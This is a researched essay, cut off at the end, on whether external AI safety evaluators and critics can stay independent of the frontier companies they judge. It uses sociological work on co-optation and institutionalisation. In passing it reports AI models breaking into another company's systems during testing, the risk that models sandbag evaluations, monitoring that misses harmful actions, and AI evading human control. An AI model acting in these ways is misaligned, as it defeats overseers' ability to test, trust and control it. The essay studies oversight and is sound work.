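# Can AI safety evaluators and critics stay independent of the companies they judge?

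## What co-optation means and how evaluators depend on AI companies

External evaluators are organisations outside the AI companies that test the companies' models or review their safety practices. Most of their work concerns frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which develop the most capable models. Lawmakers increasingly want to rely on that work. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Critics are the campaigners, researchers and advocacy groups who press the companies to change course. AI companies increasingly fund, host and hire both evaluators and critics. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that there are many questions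 about the field's independence.

In a hypothetical case, a small non-profit tests a new model a month before release and finds that the company's monitoring software misses a third of the model's harmful actions, although the company has told the public that the software works well. The non-profit tests the model through a login that the company can cancel. Its next grant comes from a fund to which the company contributes, and two of its five researchers have applied for jobs at the company. Nobody at the company makes a threat, but a manager asks whether the result is solid enough to publish, and the non-profit leaves it out of its report. The result may have been weak, or the non-profit may have been protecting its login, its grant and its researchers' job prospects. Readers of the report can't tell which, and the researchers themselves may not know.

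### Co-optation, capture, conflict of interest and independence

Co-optation means bringing critics or outsiders into an organisation's structure, funding or circle in a way that weakens their opposition, whether or not this is deliberate. Suppose a company invites its loudest critic onto a safety council, and the critic then raises objections at its meetings instead of in newspapers. This weakens public opposition even if the company sincerely wanted advice. The sociologist Philip Selznick built his account of co-optation around the separate question of how much power those brought in gain in exchange.

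Capture is when a body meant to oversee an industry serves that industry's interests instead. Under the stricter test in Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the industry must, by its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest (quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Carpenter wrote in ProMarket that capture also comes in degrees, from weak to strong. The favourite historical example is an 1892 letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission supervising the railroads satisfied the public's wish for supervision, and that the older it grew, the more it would take "the business and railroad view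 of things". Carpenter and Moss object that the letter records only what one interested observer expected. It does not show whether the commission did come to take the railroads' view.

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, describes circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as income or advancement, will unduly influence a judgement that ought to serve a primary one, such as sound research. An auditor who starts job talks with the organisation under audit has a conflict from the first conversation, even if the auditor goes on to write a harsh report.

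The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which sets standards for government auditors, distinguishes "independence of mind" from "independence in appearance". Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, is a state of mind free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance is the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that something had compromised that judgement. An evaluator can have either one without the other. For example, an evaluator who owns shares in an AI company and publishes a damaging report about it anyway is independent in fact but not in appearance. An evaluator with no visible ties who trims a report after a private threat still appears independent, although the threat has compromised their judgement.

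### What an external evaluation is, and what access it needs

In the most common kind of evaluation, the evaluator writes a set of tasks, gives them to the model, and scores its responses. The tasks might test whether the model can help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people it works for. The model stays on the company's computers, and the evaluator's software exchanges text with it through an application programming interface (API). SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, says it tests pre-release snapshots that are as close as possible to the public version, with the same tools and settings. It has also published its own reports, separately from the developers. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the companies' industry body, third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supplement the companies'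 expertise, "where appropriate".

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface, but only after the company has released it. To test earlier, an evaluator needs access to an unreleased model, which may be the near-final version, an intermediate version saved during training, or a variant without the usual refusals. Some tests also require access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it runs. Evaluators may also need documents, such as incident logs, records of what AI agents did inside the company, and the written arguments managers relied on when they judged a model safe. They may also need to interview staff, who can explain how a safeguard works in practice and where they think it is weak.

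*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluations to date have been limited to API access. Evaluators with only that access miss a good deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI models that broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing, well before there was a final version to test. Even when evaluators get a model early, missing background information can weaken their results. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's o3 model, it warned that it had limited information about the model and that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have hidden its abilities. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cited that warning in arguing for deeper access.

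Only the company can grant most of this. The weights of a leading model are among the company's most valuable secrets, and they sit on machines that it owns or rents. No outsider can buy a training snapshot or an incident log. Employees need their employer's permission to give interviews, or must be willing to risk their jobs. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but the download does not come with access to the company's documents or staff. Even researchers who probe a model through its public interface can lose their accounts or face legal threats, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* The law can require companies to give more access. The Future of Life Institute welcomed terms that would give the European Commission access to general-purpose models at every level that a provider gives its own employees. Only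 a public authority would have that power, so private evaluators would still need the company's permission.

### Money, access and careers

The most familiar form of dependence is financial. A company can pay an evaluator a fee, give it a grant, or supply free use of its models. GAO lists "undue dependence on income from a particular audited entity" among the threats to an auditor's independence. Charitable foundations can fund evaluators instead, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and too small, and proposes that the companies pay into a common fund. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry as a whole for money.

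An evaluator can refuse company money and remain dependent. METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but it cannot examine an unreleased model without the developer's consent. This is access dependence, an evaluator's need for continued permission from the company it evaluates. Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, describe an implicit pressure on researchers to avoid findings that might endanger future access. They also found that, in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funds or model access never had more than partial independence. This is partly because they define independence as the capacity to choose targets, publish freely and keep working without risk to access, so a provider's power to withdraw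 counts against an evaluator even if the provider never uses it. The result is good evidence of who holds power, but much weaker evidence that any finding changed.

The company can also set the terms of access, including the dates, the length of the visit and which systems are in scope. Charnock and colleagues warn that if reviews happen only when the company chooses, it may commission them when it expects good results. OpenAI's chief executive promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

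Evaluators may also depend on the company for workspace. Those who are embedded, meaning they work inside the company with access to its internal systems, may sit at its desks, use its laptops and let its staff screen what leaves the building. Each of these arrangements has sound security reasons, and in March 2026 an embedded METR researcher found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that would have been hard to see from outside. But embedding also brings evaluators close to the company they judge. GAO treats a long association with the audited body as a threat to independence in itself, and Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators who form close relationships with a developer's staff may have an incentive to soften what they write.

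The third channel is careers. Few people have the skills to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a frontier company or could go to one next. Evaluators who hope for such a job have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who hire. Those who have just left one may be judging former colleagues or their own work. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives see the existing evaluators as too closely tied to the top companies. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the companies are well suited to the work. Charnock and colleagues oppose a blanket ban on people with past ties, which they think would be impractical and undesirable in so small a field.

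Public argument focuses on money, perhaps partly because a grant recorded in the accounts is easier to count than a hope of being invited back. The National Academies give the same explanation for why conflict-of-interest rules in medicine focus on financial gain. They say it is no more corrupting than ambition or friendship, but is easier to measure and therefore to regulate.

### Evaluators and critics

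Evaluators produce findings, which are useful only if they are accurate and others believe them. Producing them usually requires access. Critics put public pressure on companies, and a campaign group can demand that a company stop training a model without ever having tested one. The group needs an audience, supporters, funds and a willingness to be unpopular with the company.

Co-optation therefore works differently on evaluators and critics. A company could weaken an evaluator by narrowing the scope of the test, delaying the report or declining to renew the agreement. These methods don't work on a critic who never had an agreement. A critic is more likely to be co-opted by being included, through a seat on a council, a private briefing, a grant for a joint project or a job. Each may bring influence over the company, but each also gives the critic something to lose by returning to public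 attack. Even a sound evaluation can have no effect. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded work may achieve little if its findings carry little weight in the companies' decisions.

Some organisations are both evaluators and critics. Apollo Research tests models, and its chief executive has also testified about misaligned AI in the US Senate. This matters because strong convictions are a fault in an evaluator but almost a qualification for a critic. GAO counts political and ideological convictions as a threat to an auditor's objectivity, and some AI evaluators have been criticised for ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator might therefore be entirely independent of the companies and still not be impartial. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing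 Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats financial conflicts as manageable through disclosure and recusal, and political and ideological ones as harder to identify and contain.

### What would count as lost independence

Influence of this kind could leave four sorts of trace. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Sign | Example | Where it might show | Innocent explanation |
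|---|---|---|---|
| A changed finding | A draft calls a safeguard weak and the final report calls it adequate | Earlier drafts, or a second team's repeat of the test | The company pointed out a real error |
| A withheld finding | A report omits a failed test | The evaluator's own records, or a note on what the company removed | Publication would have shown attackers a security hole |
| A question never asked | An evaluator tests a model for biological risks and never asks about the monitoring of AI agents inside the company | The agreed scope, set beside what evaluators without the tie examine | Too little time or expertise |
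| A softened demand | A group that wanted a halt to training now asks for better reporting | Its public statements before and after the tie, set beside those of similar groups | New evidence, or a judgement that the smaller demand could succeed |

Co-optation is hardest to detect when it keeps a researcher from asking a question in the first place. Changing a finding leaves an earlier draft, and withholding one usually leaves data. But a researcher who drops a topic at the planning stage, thinking it would only annoy the host company, may leave no record and may sincerely remember the decision as a matter of priorities.

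Every row has an innocent explanation because people do change their minds for good reasons. A company's engineers know their systems better than any visitor, so a good evaluator will sometimes give way to them. A persuaded evaluator, unlike a co-opted one, can give a reason that others can check and that would convince someone with nothing at stake. If the company shows that a dataset was mislabelled, the finding should change, whoever funds the evaluator. A conclusion that changes when the evidence has not is a worse sign. Charnock and colleagues propose rules that would make the difference easier to see. The company would have a limited time to point out factual errors and could redact only narrow kinds of sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

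Such rules help less when there are plausible reasons on several sides, as the National Academies observe is the case in much medical research. An honest person with a stake in the outcome can then find a respectable argument for the answer that suits them. People can also be influenced without knowing it, so a sincere denial is weak evidence that they weren't.

Close ties between an evaluator and a company are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove co-optation. The National Academies treat a conflict of interest as a judgement about the situation, not the person in it, and outsiders can rarely establish motives. Carpenter and Moss make a similar point with a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing days before the father's death, the police have good reason to investigate the son, but nowhere near enough evidence to convict him. Better evidence would come from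 comparing many judgements of the same kind made by people with such ties and people without them. That evidence is still thin for AI evaluators, and *Key Institutional Considerations* lists when, why and how they can be swayed as a matter for further research.

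## The Tennessee Valley Authority and the theory of absorbing opponents

Selznick developed his account of co-optation by studying the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government agency that needed the goodwill of people who could obstruct it. Congress created TVA in 1933 to build dams that would control floods, improve navigation and generate cheap electricity in a poor region spread over seven southern states. TVA also took over a First World War munitions complex at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and made fertiliser there. Selznick did his fieldwork in 1942 and 1943 to find out what had become of the agency's promise to work in partnership with the people of the valley, and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949.

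### Why TVA worked through the colleges

TVA had powerful enemies from the start. Private power companies stood to lose customers to it and fought it in court. Its dams would flood farms and villages, and it could compel the owners to sell. Many people in the valley also distrusted a federal agency that seemed likely to take over work their states and counties already did.

The directors answered with what they called the grass-roots policy. TVA would make its decisions in the region and carry them out through institutions that people there already knew. In farming, those were the land-grant colleges, state schools that had received federal land to fund teaching in agriculture and engineering. Each college ran an extension service, whose county agents advised farmers on crops and soil. The agents had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby of mostly better-off farmers that had grown out of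 local associations that supported the agents' work.

TVA signed agreements with the colleges of the seven states and left most contact with farmers to them. It supplied the fertiliser and much of the money, and the colleges hired extra county agents. Local farmers, with the agents' help, chose farms on which to try the fertiliser. The owner of a chosen farm got the fertiliser at little cost in return for following a plan for the whole farm and letting the neighbours see the results.

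TVA had good practical reasons for this. The agents knew the farmers and the soil, and TVA would have needed years to build a field staff as good. But Selznick wrote, in a passage that Betz (1964) quotes in *Philip Selznick*, that TVA had to adapt less to the people in general than to existing institutions with "the power to smooth or block its way". TVA then found it convenient to treat those institutions as if they were the people.

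### What TVA gave up

TVA gave up much of its control over the farm programme. It ran what was largely a fertiliser and soil programme, on terms that suited the colleges, when it could have put its own staff in the counties or experimented with who owned and worked the land. Many of TVA's agricultural staff came from the extension services, and Selznick found that they acted as the colleges' representatives inside the agency.

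Poorer farmers lost out under this arrangement. Many families in the valley were tenants or sharecroppers, who worked land they did not own. A tenant who might have to leave after the harvest could hardly commit to a plan for the whole farm, and the county agents dealt mainly with established owners. The help therefore went mostly to farmers who were already better off. The southern states ran separate colleges for white and black students, and TVA partnered with the white ones.

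The land around the reservoirs was another concession. TVA at first bought wide strips along the shore, which the public could use for forests and recreation. Its agricultural staff objected to taking so much farmland into public ownership, and TVA began buying little more than the reservoirs required. Private owners kept the rest, including shoreline that the government's new lakes had made more valuable.

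TVA also sided with the colleges against other federal agencies. The Farm Security Administration lent money to poor farmers and helped some buy land. The Soil Conservation Service sent its own experts to farms. Both bypassed the county agents, and the colleges and the Farm Bureau regarded them as rivals. Although TVA was also part of the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of reform, its agricultural staff opposed both agencies and tried to keep the Soil Conservation Service out of the valley.

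In return, TVA gained a footing in the counties, and the Farm Bureau defended it in Washington. The electricity programme, which its enemies most wanted to stop, survived and grew until TVA was the largest electric utility in the country. A director who cared mainly about electricity could reasonably have thought the farm programme a fair exchange. But as Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018) point out in *Dusty Books?*, Selznick was chiefly interested in how such adaptations changed the agency's character and purpose, and he thought the change was for the worse.

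This came about through many small decisions. Selznick wrote that everyday decisions create precedents, alliances and personal loyalties, which limit what an organisation can do next. For example, a TVA official who relied on a county agent to find forty farms one year would feel awkward supporting a rival service the next, even if nobody had asked for a favour.

### Formal and informal co-optation

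Selznick defined co-optation as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence.

He then distinguished two forms of co-optation by the problem each solves. An organisation turns to formal co-optation when it needs to look legitimate or needs an orderly way to reach the public. It creates visible positions and fills them with outsiders, who take on some of the work and responsibility. TVA and the colleges helped farmers set up local associations, which by mid-1949 served all but 10 of the valley's 125 counties. The associations mainly bought and handled fertiliser. Farmers sat on committees and did useful work, but in Selznick's account the county agents and the officials behind them kept control of policy.

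In informal co-optation, an organisation responds to pressure from particular groups that are strong enough to do damage by sharing real power with them. The colleges and the Farm Bureau influenced what TVA did about land, fertiliser and rival agencies, to an extent that no organisation chart showed. According to Hinings and colleagues, the arrangement had to stay informal because there was something illegitimate about yielding to such interests. A public agency can't easily announce that, beyond consulting farmers, it gives a private lobby a say in which federal services may enter the valley.

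Selznick concluded from this that, as a general rule, co-optation involving "an actual sharing of power will operate informally", while co-optation for the sake of legitimacy will be formal. If he was right, a public seat is poor evidence of influence, and an outsider who studies only the official committees will overrate the farmers' influence and overlook the Farm Bureau's. A later section applies this rule to company advisory boards. The rule is better read as a tendency, though, because there was an exception at TVA itself. Harcourt Morgan, one of its three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant college, and he took charge of agriculture. His seat was about the most visible in the agency, and it carried real power.

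In Selznick's case, TVA itself changed when it absorbed outside groups, although the word "absorbing" suggests that the larger body goes on as before. On farm policy, it changed more than its partners did. Selznick returned to this problem in a later book on Communist parties, *The Organizational Weapon*. As Betz explains, such a party could stay isolated and have no influence, or link itself to other organisations and risk dissolving into them. It protected itself by cutting members off from outside friends and filling their time with meetings and recruiting, so that they could enter other groups without being won over. TVA had no comparable protection when it let outside groups in, and it made concessions to them.

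### Challenges to Selznick's account

TVA's directors disagreed so bitterly that Roosevelt dismissed the chairman, Arthur Morgan (no relation to Harcourt), in 1938. Yet Selznick sometimes wrote as though the agency had a single will and an original purpose that outsiders then diverted. In *Power Plays*, the sociologist Richard Colignon re-examined TVA's early history and Selznick's book, and proposed a model based on conflict. He explains the agency's development by the manoeuvres of a network of policymakers amid the Depression, New Deal politics, rival ideologies and the promise of electricity.

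If Harcourt Morgan wanted an alliance with the colleges from his first day, the alliance was partly a victory for one faction inside TVA. That complicates the idea of co-optation, because it would be misleading to say that TVA gave in to outsiders. Betz reports a related complaint that Selznick reified organisations, treating an abstraction as a real thing with its own needs and character. Betz thought this did harm only where it got in the way of clear questions. It arguably does so here, because it discourages asking who inside the agency gained from the concessions.

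The sociologist Alvin Gouldner objected in 1955 that Selznick dwelt on the pressures that defeat democratic aims and neglected those that help to achieve them. Selznick also studied only one case, which can't show what would have happened if the TVA had hired its own field staff and defied the Farm Bureau. It might have done more for tenants, or Congress might have crippled it within a few years.

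Neither objection changes the record of who got the fertiliser, what happened to the reservoir land and which agencies TVA opposed. The difference between a visible role and actual power doesn't depend on treating TVA as one actor either. His claim about causes is much less certain. TVA may have made the concessions to survive, or some of the people in charge may have wanted them anyway, and probably both reasons played a part.

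### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

Selznick studied one case, mostly from inside the organisation that absorbed its opponents. For *The Strategy of Social Protest*, first published in 1975, the sociologist William Gamson studied the challengers' side, tracing the histories of 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, a review of the field, Giugni (1998) called the book perhaps still the most systematic attempt to measure what such groups achieve.

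Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. It won new advantages if the people it claimed to represent gained something during the challenge or afterwards. Combining the two measures gives four possible outcomes.

| | The group's constituents gained new advantages | They gained none |
|---|---|---|
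| Opponents accepted the group | Full response | Co-optation |
| Opponents did not accept the group | Pre-emption | Collapse |

Suppose a union demands a shorter working day. If the employer recognises the union and cuts the hours, that is a full response. If the employer cuts the hours but refuses to deal with the union, it has pre-empted the union. If it invites the union's leaders to monthly meetings but leaves the hours unchanged, it has co-opted them. If it does nothing and the union breaks up, the challenge has collapsed.

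Most of Gamson's groups won both acceptance and new advantages or neither, so his sample contains few cases of co-optation. Giugni notes that Gamson made little use of the four outcomes and mostly analysed acceptance and new advantages separately. His statistics therefore concern what helps groups succeed and provide little evidence about what makes a group likely to be co-opted. Groups did better if they had a single demand, offered members personal incentives to take part, and were bureaucratic, centralised and free of factions. Whether the times were quiet or turbulent made little difference, although political crises seemed to affect the outcome.

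Several researchers reanalysed the data Gamson printed in his book. Steedly and Foley (1979), using more sophisticated statistics, linked success most strongly to not trying to displace the opponent, and then to having many allies and no factions. Mirowsky and Ross (1981) found that factors under the protesters' own control, above all their beliefs, goals and organisation, mattered more than outside support. Frey and colleagues (1992) again found that groups won new advantages more often if they avoided factions and did not try to displace their opponents. These results broadly support Gamson and also suggest that opponents yield more readily to groups that don't try to displace them.

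The sociologist Jack Goldstone disagreed. In a 1980 reanalysis, he found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded, and that the timing of success depended on broad national crises. If he was right, a group that became more moderate and then won something may have won because of events it did not control. Giugni thinks this dispute helped turn researchers' attention to the political setting in which movements act.

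Other objections concern the coding. In Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981), *Three Perspectives on Three Books*, Gamson acknowledged that he had relied on secondary sources wherever possible and that, to compare the groups, he had "ripped each from its historical context". Coding a group as accepted or not therefore depends on what earlier historians thought worth recording, and they could easily have left out informal influence of the kind Selznick found in TVA's files. Gamson's scheme also counts acceptance as a form of success even if the group's constituents gain nothing. Amenta and colleagues (1992) likewise treated co-optation, meaning recognition by opponents or the state, as the first of three levels of success, though a campaigner who has stopped protesting in exchange for meetings may see it as closer to defeat.

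The two theories also classify the same facts differently. TVA consulted the colleges, shared its programme with them and adopted many of their positions. By Gamson's measures that would be a full response, because the colleges won both acceptance and advantages, but Selznick made it his main example of informal co-optation. Selznick used the word for a way of dealing with a threat, which may require the organisation to concede a great deal, whereas Gamson used it for an exchange in which the outsiders gain only recognition. "Co-opted" can therefore mean either that the insiders placated their critics while conceding little or that the critics got much of what they wanted, and anyone who uses the word should make clear which.

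The result also depends on when one looks. Rochon and Mazmanian (1993) argued that groups may win substantial gains more easily once they have some acceptance. If so, a group with a seat but no results could be at an early stage of success. Piven and Cloward, who studied poor people's movements, held that those in power usually withdraw concessions when disorder subsides, and that movements do better if they avoid building strong organisations. Later researchers have described such changes as stages in the life of a movement. Success is also harder to judge if a group changes its goals. A group that wanted a ban but settled for a reporting rule, and got it, can look like a full success, though its founders might call it co-opted.

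Even when a campaign appears to have succeeded, it can be hard to tell what caused the result. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused North Sea oil installation, at sea. Greenpeace called for a boycott, drivers in Germany avoided Shell's petrol stations, and the company dropped the plan. Giugni warns that we can't rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, persuaded Shell to drop it. Similarly, a critic who joins a company's council and then turns quiet may have gone quiet for some other reason.

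Gamson complained in 1981 that other scholars had oversimplified his finding on violence. Fewer than 30% of the groups he studied had violent encounters. Those that fought back did slightly better than average, while those that were only victims all failed. Many readers concluded that violence works, which Gamson had expressly rejected. He thought that violence came from impatience among groups that were already confident and gaining ground, so the same strength could explain both the violence and the success. A similar problem may arise when companies give seats to their critics. If they invite mainly critics who are already moderate, the critics inside will be milder than those outside even if having a seat changed nobody's views.

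### Whom organisations choose to absorb

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik explained whom organisations try to absorb. Their theory, resource dependence, starts from the fact that every organisation needs money, materials, permission or public support from others, who can then make demands. The dependence is greater if the resource is very important, the other party decides who gets it, and there is no good substitute. An organisation can reduce the risk by finding other suppliers or merging with the one it has. It can also co-opt the supplier, for example by giving a banker a seat on the board, in the hope of gaining information, support and a friendlier hearing. In exchange, it gives up some of its freedom to act.

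On this view, the side that depends more on the other will usually make the larger concessions, whichever side issued the invitation. TVA fits this pattern well. It needed access to farmers, which the colleges controlled through the county agents, and building a substitute would have taken years. The farmers in the local associations controlled much less that TVA needed, and they got much less power.

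AI companies and their evaluators depend on each other for different things. The evaluator needs access to models and documents. The company may want a credible outside judgement, or the approval of a critic whom the public trusts. The company probably has more power if several evaluators could do the same test and none could do it without the company's permission. The evaluator may gain power if a law or a large customer requires that particular evaluator's verdict.

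Selznick's case raises two questions about any such arrangement. The first is whether the person brought inside gained real power or only a seat. Evidence of power would be a decision that went differently because of them, such as a delayed release or a test the company had not wanted. The second is which side changed. Answering that requires comparing both the company's conduct and the evaluator's reports or the critic's demands before and after the arrangement began, since someone who had watched only the colleges would have a very different picture of what happened at TVA.

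## How community mediation and AI safety turned from movements into professions

Over many years, a movement can also draw close to the institutions it criticises without a bargain like the one TVA made with the colleges. Institutionalisation is the process by which a protest movement acquires paid staff, stable funding, standards and accepted channels. Most movements that last institutionalise to some degree, and sociologists have argued for more than a century about whether this must change their goals.

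### Three theories of institutionalisation

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the most pessimistic account in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing mainly on the German Social Democrats. Their party stood for equality, yet a small group of permanent leaders ran it. Michels thought this would happen in any large organisation, and called it the "iron law of oligarchy". Someone has to keep the accounts, edit the newspaper and negotiate, and full-time officials soon know far more about this work than ordinary members, who are mostly glad to leave it to them. The officials also come to depend on their salaries, which they would lose if the party were banned, so they avoid risks and gradually care more about keeping the organisation going than about its original aims.

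Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in a 1966 article that movement organisations don't inevitably abandon their original goals. They thought an organisation's direction depended on its members and its surroundings. For instance, leaders can't easily drop the cause if members can leave for a more radical rival. Groups that demand a lot from their members also resist outside pressure better, and some leaders are more radical than their followers. But almost any outcome can be made to fit this account unless someone specifies the conditions beforehand.

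Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argue that the damage starts while the protest is still going on. Poor people have little money and few connections, so their power comes from disruption, such as strikes and sit-ins. Organisers who sign up members and meet officials during a protest take people off the streets, and the officials lose interest once the disruption stops. The main counterargument is that protest needs organisation. The bureaucratic groups Gamson studied did better than the others, and the sociologist Aldon Morris later traced the civil rights protests to black churches and local groups that supplied money, meeting places and leaders.

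### How US courts took up community mediation

A mediator is a neutral third person who helps the two sides of a dispute reach their own agreement, whereas a judge imposes a decision. According to *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005), advocates of community mediation in the United States valued volunteers, social justice and local control, as well as a cheaper alternative to court. The paper traces how the movement became tied to the courts over the following quarter of a century. Its model has four stages: the courts begin to deal with the movement, adopt its language and methods, draw in its leaders and fund its programmes, and finally set its rules.

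Raymond Shonholtz, a former legal aid lawyer, founded the San Francisco Community Boards in 1977. He wanted neighbourhoods to control their own justice system, entirely outside the existing one. Such programmes refused cases from the police or courts unless the authorities dropped all charges, on the grounds that a person facing prosecution was not free to refuse mediation (Harrington and Merry, *Ideological Production*, 1988).

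The courts took an interest because they were short of time and hoped mediation would relieve them of minor quarrels between people who knew each other. This early contact brought the movement attention and a possible supply of cases, and had few drawbacks.

Officials and lawyers then took up the movement's vocabulary. The Justice Department set up three Neighborhood Justice Centers as national models, and court-linked programmes trained ordinary citizens to mediate, much as the neighbourhood programmes did. But "community justice" now meant a service provided to a neighbourhood, whereas Shonholtz had meant neighbours governing themselves. The shared words helped win support from both Democrats and Republicans, but they also hid this disagreement about aims. In Congress, the American Bar Association fought for a community mediation bill that eventually replaced a consumer rights bill.

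Most of the money went to the courts' version of community mediation, while neighbourhood programmes relied mainly on private foundations. By the mid-1980s there were about 350 community mediation programmes, and nearly two thirds resembled those attached to courts. The independent programmes also ran short of cases. One in New England, modelled on the Community Boards, could not attract enough people directly and reluctantly began to accept court referrals. Some state court systems pay centres partly by the number of cases they handle, according to the Resolution Systems Institute, so a centre that turns referrals away may also lose income.

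The mediators changed as well. Harrington and Merry observed 169 mediation sessions and interviewed 47 mediators in three New England programmes. In each programme, a small group handled a disproportionate share of the cases, trained newcomers and defined good practice. Most of this group saw neutrality as central to the job. The pattern was similar in the community programme and the court-affiliated one, so pressure from the courts can't fully explain it.

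Finally, court rules in some jurisdictions made mediation compulsory for certain kinds of case. Supporters argued that it remained consensual because nobody had to accept a settlement, but the parties no longer chose whether to take part. Leaders of the neighbourhood programmes also opposed standard credentials, which they expected would lead to professionals replacing volunteers. By 2002 Florida had more than 5,000 certified mediators (Della Noce et al., 2002, *Assimilative, Autonomous, or Synergistic Visions*). Codes of ethics still describe the parties' self-determination as the fundamental principle of mediation, but *The Inevitable Price of Institutionalization* asks whether the term means the same in a court programme as it did to the people who started the movement. Press (2003) judged that institutionalisation in Florida had brought many benefits but also reasons for concern.

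The courts may not have taken over an outside movement. The federal government had paid for court-linked pilot programs in Columbus, Ohio, and Dorchester, Massachusetts, in the early 1970s, before the Community Boards existed. The history looks at least partly like a contest between two groups of reformers who used the same words, which the better-funded group won. Harrington and Merry also did not try to measure whether people with a dispute ended up worse off. Nor did the courts absorb community mediation completely. A later survey of 174 centres, *Collaboration and citizen participation in community mediation centers*, found that they had several sources of funding and broadly representative boards, although citizens had a weaker part in decisions.

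### A failed attempt at a Texas waste site

David Murphree, Stuart Wright and Helen Rose Ebaugh (1996) studied a dispute over a toxic waste site in Texas, where an attempt to co-opt local opponents failed. They distinguished three tactics. Channelling steers opposition into a more manageable form, such as negotiation. Inclusion gives opponents a place in the process, so they share responsibility for the result. Salience control makes their main issue seem less pressing. For example, a company might answer fears about drinking water with a promise of jobs.

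Opponents of a waste site have advantages that mediators lacked. They don't need money, cases or permission from the developer to keep objecting. Their demand is hard to reinterpret, because a town either gets the site or doesn't. And anyone who negotiates for the town has to live among neighbours who will bear the consequences.

Such resistance can work on a large scale. After 1979, US authorities looked for new sites for low-level radioactive waste, and often used social and political data to pick communities that seemed unlikely to fight. Sherman counted nearly 1,000 opposition events, which stopped every proposed new site. But these residents wanted to prevent something, while the mediators wanted to provide a service. A movement that aims to build something usually needs partners, who will set conditions for their support.

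### From extinction risk to evaluations

The AI safety movement grew out of the fear that machines more capable than humans could escape control and cause human extinction. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, its members deliberately avoided the public for years and worked through researchers, executives and policymakers, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build such machines. That fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* spread the concern about extinction but was also part of the reason OpenAI was founded.

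The AI safety movement had money and paid staff early. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk from AI seriously. This spending helped produce trained people who found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Some of the same donors were early investors in Anthropic.

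Evaluations suited a movement of this kind because they needed technical skill and offered a way to influence policy without a public fight. Companies could also adopt them, and now test their own models for dangerous abilities. Some have published policies that tie safeguards to the results. METR, which helped develop the idea, described its work on such policies as a first step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves".

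The four stages fit AI safety only partly. The companies adopted the movement's language and methods and hired many of its people. But people worried about AI risk also helped found some of the companies, so the movement was never entirely outside them. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, said in a survey of 17 AI safety experts that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

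The two fields differ more in the last stage. Courts could regulate mediators by law, but AI companies can bind evaluators only through contracts and control of access. A legislature could override both, so companies that now choose their evaluators may later have to accept ones they didn't choose.

A new public campaign has also formed alongside the profession. In March 2026 a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and groups such as the British non-profit ControlAI now pay popular YouTube channels for videos about extinction risk. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 to study how AI could evade human control, came to think the field had plenty of research but too few people explaining it to the public. This development fits Zald and Ash's account better than Michels's, because impatient members can join other groups.

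### The argument that evaluations absorbed the movement

An adviser to ControlAI made the fullest case against evaluations in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, subtitled *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. The essay criticizes METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

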